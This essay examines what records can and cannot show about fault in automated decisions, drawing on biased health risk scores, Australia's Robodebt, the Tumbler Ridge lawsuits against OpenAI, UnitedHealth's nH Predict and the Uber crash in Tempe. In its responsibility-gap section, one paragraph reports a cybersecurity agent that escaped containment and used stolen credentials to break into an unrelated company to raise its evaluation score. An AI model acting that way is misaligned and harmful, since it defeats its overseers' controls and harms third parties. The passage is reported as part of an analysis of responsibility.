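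Nor is disclosure always necessary. A tax authority has good reason to hide how it picks returns to audit, because cheats would adjust their returns to avoid attention. With cryptographic methods like those that let a bank commit to its model in advance, the authority could prove certain facts about its software while keeping the software secret. Kroll and colleagues want these methods to establish what they call procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker applied a fixed set of rules consistently. It has four parts:

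- The same rule produced every decision.
- The decision-maker settled and recorded the rule before knowing whom it would affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controls any random choices.

These conditions protect people from favouritism and from rules invented after the fact. But Kroll and colleagues say that the conditions do not guarantee good policy. An emergency department could satisfy all four and still treat its patients in alphabetical order.

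### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used example at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

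Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This happened because the software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, which the health system treated as a measure of how much care the patient would need. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, report that care for Black patients cost an average of $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose two patients have the same four conditions, but one patient's care will cost $9,000 next year and the other's $7,200. Software that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher. "Higher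 expected costs" would be a faithful explanation of the ranking, but it would not show that the patients were equally ill.

To discover the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know how ill the patients were. They linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings, and used the hospital's records of how patients described their own race. To explain the problem, they also needed to know what the developer had built the software to predict. Without that kind of information, they write, researchers can document a disparity but only guess at its mechanism.

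This case only partly supports Selbst and Barocas. Researchers could show from medical records that the rule was bad, without reading the developer's internal documents. They could do this because the software had a stated goal, to identify patients with complex health needs, and they could measure those needs. If a health system had openly set out to find its most expensive patients, predicting costs would have suited that purpose, and the argument would have been about the purpose itself. The medical records also could not show why the developer chose cost or whether anyone there had objected.

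Smart and Kasirzadeh think that understanding this case also requires knowing about the society around the software. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to give only one A. Mary gets it, and someone explains that she wrote an original and thoughtful exam. Even if she did, several students could have written such exams and only one could have got the A, so the explanation has to include the grading system. In the same way, they argue, pointing to cost as the main factor in the risk scores leaves out the poorer access to care that made Black patients' costs misleadingly low. They call an account that includes such facts "socio-structural".

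An explanation like this helps developers fix the software and suggests where else cost might be a bad measure of need. It is less useful for assigning responsibility, and a developer could use it to shift the blame to society. Unequal access to care explains why the costs were misleading, but it doesn't settle whether the people who decided to predict costs should have known better.

### Robodebt: a false debt from correct arithmetic

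Australia's Robodebt scheme was far simpler. The government used it from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

The robodebt scheme relied heavily on income averaging. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains that the scheme averaged many people's income over the financial year and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. The scheme treated the difference as evidence of a debt.

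Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The year has 26 fortnights, so they earn 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 in total, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| Per fortnight | Working half of the year | Benefit half of the year |
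|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |

The last figure comes from 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50. Based on the averaged income, this person would have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and would owe A$5,850, but they actually owe nothing.

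The yearly income is accurate, the arithmetic is correct, and almost anyone could follow the explanation. The calculation could also satisfy all of Kroll and colleagues' conditions, since an official could apply the same formula to everyone and get the same answer each time. The mistake is assuming that earnings are steady all year. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this assumption is unlikely to be accurate for many people who don't work standard full-time hours. It is especially unlikely to be accurate for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

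Deciding whether a person owed money took little evidence. Payslips would show when the person had earned the income, and the law set out how to calculate the benefit. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that, while the scheme was still running, many first-tier decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected the use of averaging. These rulings did not establish how the government came to adopt the method, or who was responsible.

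That took the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It had to find out how the scheme came about, who was behind it and why. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints part of the commission's report, the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and the commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received more than 10,000 exhibits.

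The commission needed all this to trace the decisions of the people who designed, approved and defended the scheme, not to understand the averaging. The scheme continued for almost three years after it came under heavy criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

The documents revealed government legal advice that no explanation of the calculation, however complete, would have shown. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reprints from the report, Holmes describes internal advice that seemed to be based on the "extraordinary assumption" that anyone with an averaging debt must have failed to report a change in income. This mattered because the government could charge a penalty only if the recipient had broken the reporting rules. The person in the worked example had reported everything correctly but could still have faced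 a penalty on top of the false debt.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports on a further investigation into six people whom the royal commission had referred to it.

### What an explanation is still good for

Some philosophers conclude that explanations matter little as long as a system is accurate. Alex London, for example, argues that requiring explanations in medicine could harm patients if the explainable system is worse at diagnosis. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) replies that even someone who cares only about results should want explanations, because the results also depend on how people use the system.

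Several experiments that Buijsman cites show that a more accurate AI system does not always lead to better decisions. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. When it disagreed with them, they usually kept their first answer. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those whose system had 85% accuracy put in less effort and did worse than those whose system had 75% accuracy.

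It is less clear that explanations solve this. In several studies, showing people the most important factors or a counterfactual did little or nothing to improve their decisions. Buijsman answers that these explanations didn't improve people's understanding of the system either, so we can't learn much from the studies about how understanding would affect decisions. That may be right, but the claim that explanations help becomes hard to test if an explanation that fails to help doesn't count as a real one. There is better support for the claim from a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make an answer easier to check. People in those studies relied less on wrong answers and performed better overall.

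Buijsman is more convincing about correcting mistakes. Someone can accept all the facts behind a decision and still object to the reasoning, but only if they know what it was. In the Robodebt example, the recipient and the government agree that the year's income was A$26,000 but disagree about whether to average it over the whole year. A recipient who knows only that the debt is A$5,850 may not know to dispute the averaging and send in payslips that show the error.

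Buijsman doesn't want to ban every system that people cannot explain. If one produces better results despite these problems, Buijsman accepts that the argument from results does not count against it. Buijsman prefers to move such systems away from the final decision. For example, one system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests tests that would make the diagnosis more certain, and doctors then decide based on the results. At one health insurer, software approves straightforward claims and an employee examines the rest without its help, so a person can always explain a refusal.

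A triage tool could work like the sepsis system, suggesting an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and leaving the ranking to the nurse. The hospital could then cite the result to justify the woman's category. But if the tool failed to suggest the test, the hospital would again have an unexplained omission, which the nurse might never have noticed.

The tool's current explanation can at least guide the search for other evidence. "No chest pain" gives the woman's lawyer a reason to ask how the company tested the tool on people who had heart attacks without chest pain, which other versions it considered, and whether any hospital had complained about missed cases. Without that clue, the lawyer could face a large set of documents, though fewer than the Robodebt commission's 958,000, and not know what to look for.

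## Fault: what people knew and what they had a duty to do

If the woman's lawyer learns that forty hospitals had complained about missed heart attacks, the case against the software company becomes much stronger, although the record of what happened to her that afternoon stays the same. The company is probably at fault if it received those complaints and did nothing, but it may not be if it tested its tool carefully and heard of no problems.

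Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that people are to blame only if they had control over what they did and knew what they were doing and what might result. A nurse lacks control if the hospital's software won't let her change a category. She lacks knowledge if she can change it but has no way of knowing that the tool misses women's heart attacks. Ignorance doesn't always excuse people, because they can be to blame for failing to find out.

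Negligence law addresses similar questions using the terms duty, breach and foreseeability. Duty concerns whether the defendant had to take care to protect the injured person at all. A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken. Foreseeability matters to both, since people have no legal duty to guard against harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. The legal standard can be harsher than the moral standard, because someone who did their best may still fall short of the legal one.

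In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed breach as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a proper test of the triage tool on women would have cost $300,000, and there was a 20% chance that the tool had a flaw, which the test would have caught, that would go on to do $5 million of harm. Then *P* × *L* is $1 million, and skipping the test was careless.

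Courts rarely do this calculation, but it shows which facts they need. The record of one patient's visit contains one small part of *L* and almost nothing about *B* or *P*. *P* is the probability of harm as it reasonably appeared beforehand, so the fact that the harm happened does not raise it to 100%. To estimate *P*, the lawyer has to find out what the company's staff had seen and what they could have checked.

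### When outputs prove knowledge

Inputs and outputs are direct evidence of knowledge if someone at the company saw them. Lawyers call this "notice". In Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, the user who emailed the chatbot's replies to the help centre gave the company notice of those replies, regardless of what it had known before.

Notice of repeated errors is more damaging to a company than notice of one. Suppose the software company believes that its tool ranks 5% of heart attack patients too low, and a hospital reports that this happened to 10 of its last 50 women with heart attacks. If the true rate were 5%, a result at least this bad would occur by chance about once in 6,300 such batches. A single missed heart attack could be bad luck, but the hospital's report would give the company good reason to think that something was wrong with the tool, even if it had no idea what.

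What a company knows is less clear when only its software has received the information. If a user tells a chatbot that she is 15, her statement is in the company's logs, but perhaps no employee has read it. Courts normally treat what an employee learns at work as known to the employer, but software isn't an employee. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between computer programs, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is hard to apply to a language model, whose developers never anticipated the particular conversation.

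### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. One of his examples is a lift that learns by trial and error where to wait for passengers, and leaves a business executive stranded long enough to lose money. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
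2. With an ordinary machine, someone meets this condition. The manufacturer decides how the machine behaves, and the operator can follow the manual.
3. A learning machine works out its own rules from experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or fully control what it does.
4. Therefore neither is responsible for harm that results from what it learned.
5. The machine cannot be responsible either.
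6. So nobody is, and society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

Matthias thought that giving them up was unrealistic. His third premise needs some updating, because the weights of most language models stay fixed during use. Such a model is unpredictable mainly because its learned rule is too complicated for anyone to anticipate and its words are chosen partly at random. The argument works about as well with that change.

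The usual reply to the first premise is that people can be responsible for something they couldn't control at the time if they chose to put themselves in that position. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but could have decided not to drive. By the same reasoning, a company can be held responsible for choosing to release a system it can't predict.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) makes this point with dice. Suppose that five rolls in a row showing the same number would somehow cause damage. The maker of a fair die cannot know when this will happen, but did choose the odds. Hilbert gives the chance as 0.01%, which is right for a run of one particular number. For a run of any number it is

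6 × (1/6)^5 = 1/1,296

or about 0.08%. If 10,000 customers each roll a die five times, the maker should expect about eight accidents, and the chance of none at all is less than 1 in 2,000. The maker can't name the customers who will have the accidents but can warn all of them.

AI companies sometimes have figures of this kind. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that would be 630,000 people. A company that publishes such an estimate can hardly say later that it didn't foresee this kind of risk. But the estimate doesn't show that anyone at the company knew about a particular user.

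A predictable rate of harm also doesn't prove fault. Car makers are practically certain that some of their cars will kill people, but nobody thinks this alone makes them negligent. Fault depends on whether the company could have made the harm rarer at a reasonable cost and whether it gave adequate warning. The reply to Matthias shows that there is somebody whose conduct can be judged, but not that they are to blame.

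Hilbert argues more broadly that human intention enters at every layer of machine learning. People choose the objective that training will optimise, then the data and the methods for refining the model. A deployer writes the system prompt and decides who may use the service, and a user types the request. After release, someone decides whether to watch for harm and correct it. Even when one model trains another, a person set up the arrangement. On this view, human intention would drop out only if a system could replace its own objectives with ones that did not derive from human input, and Hilbert says no existing system can.

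In one of Hilbert's examples, an operator switched off a cybersecurity agent's safety classifiers to measure its raw ability. To get a better score in its evaluation, the agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company, taking about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. Nobody had told it to attack that company, but people had given it the goal and removed the safeguards, and Hilbert thinks this deepens their responsibility.

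That seems right for this agent, because an escape is the kind of thing that safeguards and containment exist to prevent. The general claim proves less than it appears to, because developers of harmless models also choose objectives and data on purpose, so intention doesn't distinguish a careless developer from a careful one. Hilbert therefore grades each party by what it knew or should have known, on a scale from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. Fault then depends mostly on the old condition of knowledge. If a model did a kind of harm that no reasonable person could have foreseen, Hilbert's scale would assign little or no fault to anyone, even though every choice behind it was intentional. Matthias's gap remains in such cases, though they are probably much rarer than he supposed.

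Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci deny that there is only one gap. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they distinguish:

- A culpability gap, when a harm occurs and nobody can fairly be blamed.
- A moral accountability gap, when people can no longer understand or explain to each other what they did with the system.
- A public accountability gap, when citizens can't get an account of a public body's decisions.
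- An active responsibility gap, when the people who build or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to meet their obligations.

They think that organisations and laws can cause these gaps as well as technology. Robodebt supports this view, since it involved no machine learning and the people who received its false debts still struggled to get an explanation of who had decided what. The remedies also differ. A hospital could reduce the active responsibility gap by teaching its nurses when to distrust the triage tool, and research into the model's internals would not replace that training.

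### What OpenAI's staff saw before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco in April. On 2 September, students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The provincial government is also suing.

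In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account over violent content. The company closed the account and did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's investigators read the flagged conversations, judged that there was a credible threat to real people, and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's leaders overruled them. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that one April complaint cites a Wall Street Journal article about the internal discussions. The April suits allege that the leaders refused because a report to the police would have revealed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT and endangered a stock market flotation worth nearly $1 trillion.

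The September complaints name Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose team handles public relations. They allege "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. Lawyers use that phrase for something a client believes but can't yet prove firsthand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and said that the investigators report to Kwon. No court has decided who is right.

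OpenAI says the account did not meet its criteria for reporting to the police. According to Futurism, the company has argued that its leaders, unlike its safety staff, did not think the conversations pointed to an imminent threat, and it has also cited users' privacy. If that is accurate, the leaders and safety staff disagreed about the same conversations, so a court could read all of them without learning which view prevailed or whether the decision-makers weighed the danger honestly.

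Whether the leaders applied OpenAI's policy or overrode it may depend on the word "imminent". In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations suggest "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Investigators could have found the threat credible but not imminent, in which case the leaders may have been applying the policy. One complaint, however, says the investigators found it both. To settle this, a court would want the reviewers' notes and the criteria as they stood in June 2025. The April 2026 wording is weak evidence of those criteria, because OpenAI says it has since strengthened how it assesses and escalates threats.

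Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it may have been. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts, 5 of which belong to people who will attack someone. If the reviewers recognise 4 of the 5 and wrongly suspect 2% of the rest, they will recommend reporting 204 people to the police, of whom 200 are harmless. A company could reasonably hesitate to report them all, or reasonably decide that stopping four attacks was worth 200 needless police visits. The real figures would matter a good deal, because leaders who rejected one of five recommendations that year would have more to explain than if they had rejected one of five thousand.

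The second account raises another question of fault, because the plaintiffs say Van Rootselaar followed OpenAI's instructions for opening a new account after a ban. The message OpenAI sent when it closed the first account, and the company's rules for recognising returning users, would be better evidence on this than anything in the conversations.

Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. An apology doesn't establish a legal duty, and under the federal rules of evidence the plaintiffs generally can't use safety improvements made after a harm to prove negligence. The rule exists so that companies aren't discouraged from fixing problems.

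### The ruling on the chat logs

OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket seal. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found the defendants had not "met their burden" of giving specific and compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. She considered sealing everything "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations.

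OpenAI had relied on British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley noted that the RCMP hadn't asked for the material to be sealed and that the province opposed sealing it. The requests had been pending for more than a month, and no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. OpenAI also hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

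Corley ordered the release of the documents on 8 December, with narrow redactions. Conversations about weapons and explosives stay out of public view, and the parties have 14 days to discuss how to file them under seal. The order concerns access to court documents and does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent or whether the plaintiffs' claims about its staff are true.

According to the ruling, a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The logs are the best evidence of those responses, but they are much less useful for the other questions in the case.

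| Question | What the chat logs can show | What else a court would need |
|---|---|---|
| What did ChatGPT reply? | Almost everything, if the logs cover both accounts | Confirmation that they are complete |
| Did anyone at OpenAI read the conversations? | Nothing | Records of the June 2025 flag and of who reviewed it |
| Did staff recommend calling the police? | Nothing | Reviewers' notes, messages and testimony |
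| Who decided against it, and why? | Nothing | Messages between leaders, the criteria then in force, and testimony |
| Did OpenAI have a duty to warn? | Whether there was a threat against an identifiable person | A ruling on the law |
| Would a warning have prevented the attack? | Very little | Evidence from the police and others in British Columbia |

Courts can order companies to hand over internal messages. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) describes such an order against OpenAI in a copyright case, where the judge found that most of the requested documents did not count as legal advice. A similar dispute over what counts as legal advice could easily arise over Tumbler Ridge, because Kwon says the legal department works with the investigators on these decisions.

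### Whether there was a duty to warn

OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the suits. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's view that the case involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. In a later motion, made public on 7 December with most of its redactions removed, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to tell the police.

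American law generally doesn't require people to warn others about what a third person might do, except in certain relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI told the court that it does not have this "special duty to warn".

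OpenAI differs from a therapist in several ways that help its case. A therapist has professional training and a modest number of patients, and the duty concerns a victim the therapist can identify. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and a broad duty might push it to report many harmless people who were frightened, angry or writing fiction.

On the other hand, the plaintiffs claim that trained staff had already found the threat. They also accuse OpenAI of aiding the attack, which is a different claim from failing to warn. People ordinarily have a duty to take some care not to increase a danger through their own conduct, even if they have no relationship like a therapist's with a patient. If the court treats ChatGPT's replies as part of OpenAI's conduct, the logs become more important and the internal discussion somewhat less so.

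A court may decide whether OpenAI had a duty without examining the evidence. On a motion to dismiss, a judge normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so OpenAI could win even if its staff did everything the plaintiffs say they did. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the law should require companies to report violent threats instead of leaving them to regulate themselves. A statute could settle whether companies have a duty to report in future cases, though companies and courts would still argue about which threats it covered.

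OpenAI's motion also defends what ChatGPT wrote, accusing the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These totals are hard to assess without knowing how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered. With 1,800 refusals, it would have answered about 18 if it refused 99% of dangerous requests, and 200 if it refused 90%.

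The refusals could also help either side argue about what the company knew. They suggest that the safeguards usually worked, but each one also means the software treated a request as one it should not answer. The company was able to count 1,800 refusals after the attack, so it could perhaps have counted them before, and the plaintiffs may argue that it should have. The monitoring records should show whether any person was alerted.

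According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI also rejects the claim that updates in the autumn of 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI says that after a series of cautious replies, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version, talked about switching to another AI tool, and from then on used ChatGPT over 90% less. This is decent evidence that the newer version was stricter, at least with this user. The plaintiffs could answer that it also shows OpenAI was able to make a stricter version, and ask when the company could first have released it.

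OpenAI takes a similar position in a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting. The defence about knowledge is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI accepts that it flagged and closed the account. In Florida, the transcript could show what the attacker told ChatGPT, but the plaintiff would still need to show that someone at OpenAI saw it or should have.

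### UnitedHealth and the 1% target

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows more concretely what internal documents can add. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called it a "care-support tool", which implies that staff made the decisions. But an investigation by the news outlet STAT, cited by Ignacio Cofone in a piece for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, found that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions.

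If the tool predicted 20 days, 1% would be less than five hours. Staff who had to meet that target for every patient would have had almost no control over the decision, whatever their job titles suggested. If the target applied only to the average across many patients, they would have had much more room for judgement. The tool's inputs and outputs would not show whether the target applied to each patient or only to the average.

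In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce its policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on how its internal AI review board works. It did not order the company to publish the source code. The order concerns what the patients' lawyers may see, and is not a finding that UnitedHealth did anything wrong.

The policies could show who had authority to depart from a prediction, and on what grounds. If they required a doctor's review and none took place, that would be evidence of a breach. A policy is weaker evidence of what people did, especially if it was written with legal scrutiny in mind.

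Training materials could show whether the company taught staff to treat the prediction as one opinion among several or as the date on which coverage should end. They could also show whether anyone told staff about the kinds of patient for whom the tool tended to be wrong. This bears on what a particular employee could have known.

The performance records may matter most for showing who controlled the decisions. If employees who approved longer stays got worse reviews or lost their jobs, it would be unfair to blame the remaining staff for following the tool, and the managers who set the target would be more responsible. If many employees missed the target and nothing happened to them, UnitedHealth's claim that the tool only supported decisions would look more accurate.

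The documents about the review board could show what senior people knew, when they knew it and which alternatives they considered. It would be worth checking whether those documents include two figures from Cofone's account. According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed a denial won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that means fewer than 20 appeals and at most about 18 reversals.

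People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than nine in ten. But even if only 10% of the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed were wrong, nearly 1,000 patients would have lost care they were entitled to, while the appeals helped 18. A run of reversals like that gives a company notice of a possible problem, and checking a few hundred of the unappealed denials would have cost little. The board's minutes could show whether anybody proposed doing so. If nobody showed the board these figures, the patients' lawyers will want to know who had them and decided not to pass them on.

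## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers, users and victims

Suppose the triage company ignored complaints about missed heart attacks, the hospital never asked how the tool performed on women, and the nurse accepted category 4 although the woman looked ill. All three may be at fault, and someone has to decide how much responsibility each bears. The record of that afternoon mostly covers what the nurse did, although the nurse probably did least to create the danger.

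Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum named it as one of four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. Cooper and colleagues, a group that includes Nissenbaum, revisited the four barriers in the light of machine learning:

- **Many hands:** so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose work caused the harm.
- **"Bugs":** developers treat errors as unavoidable, so nobody answers for them.
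- **The computer as scapegoat:** people blame the machine and stop looking for a responsible human.
- **Ownership without liability:** companies own the software but disclaim responsibility for it, often in terms of service that users click through.

Ordinary software already had the problem of many hands, because separate teams write it and build on other people's code. Machine learning involves even more groups. One may choose the data and define the task, another may train many versions and pick the best, and a third may monitor that version in use. They may also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. If the adapted model does harm in a specialised job, the company that trained the original may have failed to say what it was unsuitable for, or those who adapted it may have failed to check. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing such harms is a technical challenge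 people can meet.

The excuse about bugs has become more plausible since 1996 because statistical systems normally make some errors. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, testing suggests that a system for detecting skin cancer will be right 94% of the time. When it misjudges a patient, its developers can say that they expected some errors. As with the missed heart attacks, this excuse works much better for a single case than for a pattern. Somebody can still be at fault for failing to plan for an expected error.

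### The person nearest the machine

People looking for a human to blame may choose the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control. She compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

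Elish's main examples were the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although the plant's staff had misleading instruments and the pilots had to take over suddenly from an autopilot. Case studies like these show that operators can be blamed for accidents that the system also contributed to, but not how often this happens.

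### What the car recorded in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber was both developer and deployer, so the case involves fewer companies than many, but its record is unusually detailed.

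The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg as the car approached her at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
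| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
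| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as something new and motionless. The design also made little allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

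Uber had programmed the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

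The log also allows a rough test of the delay. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9.0 metres per second squared. From 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, its stopping distance would have been

19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 20.7 metres

If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to engage, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39, so the braking design was probably a but-for cause of her death. But removing the delay alone would have helped much less, because Uber's software also limited how hard and how abruptly the car could brake.

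Another camera, facing the operator, showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no input for the previous 19 minutes, and records from streaming companies showed her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

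### What the log left out

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch either the road or the automated system. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The agency listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and not dealing with their inattention. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

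| Conclusion | What the car recorded | What else investigators used |
|---|---|---|
| The software never identified a pedestrian | Each classification and predicted path | Information about the software's design |
| The operator was watching a show | Video of her looking down, with the phone out of view | Streaming records that police had obtained |
| An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash | Speeds and positions | Visibility and braking tests at the site |
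| Uber supervised its operators poorly | Video that supervisors rarely watched | Interviews with supervisors, disciplinary records |
| Uber managed safety poorly | Almost nothing | Company policies and staffing |
| Arizona's oversight was too weak | Nothing | Executive orders, and other states' rules |
| Drugs possibly affected Herzberg's judgement | Nothing | A blood test |

Someone with only the sensor log might blame the engineers, since the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and did not brake. The video shifts attention to the operator, Vasquez, and Uber's records shift much of it back to the company.

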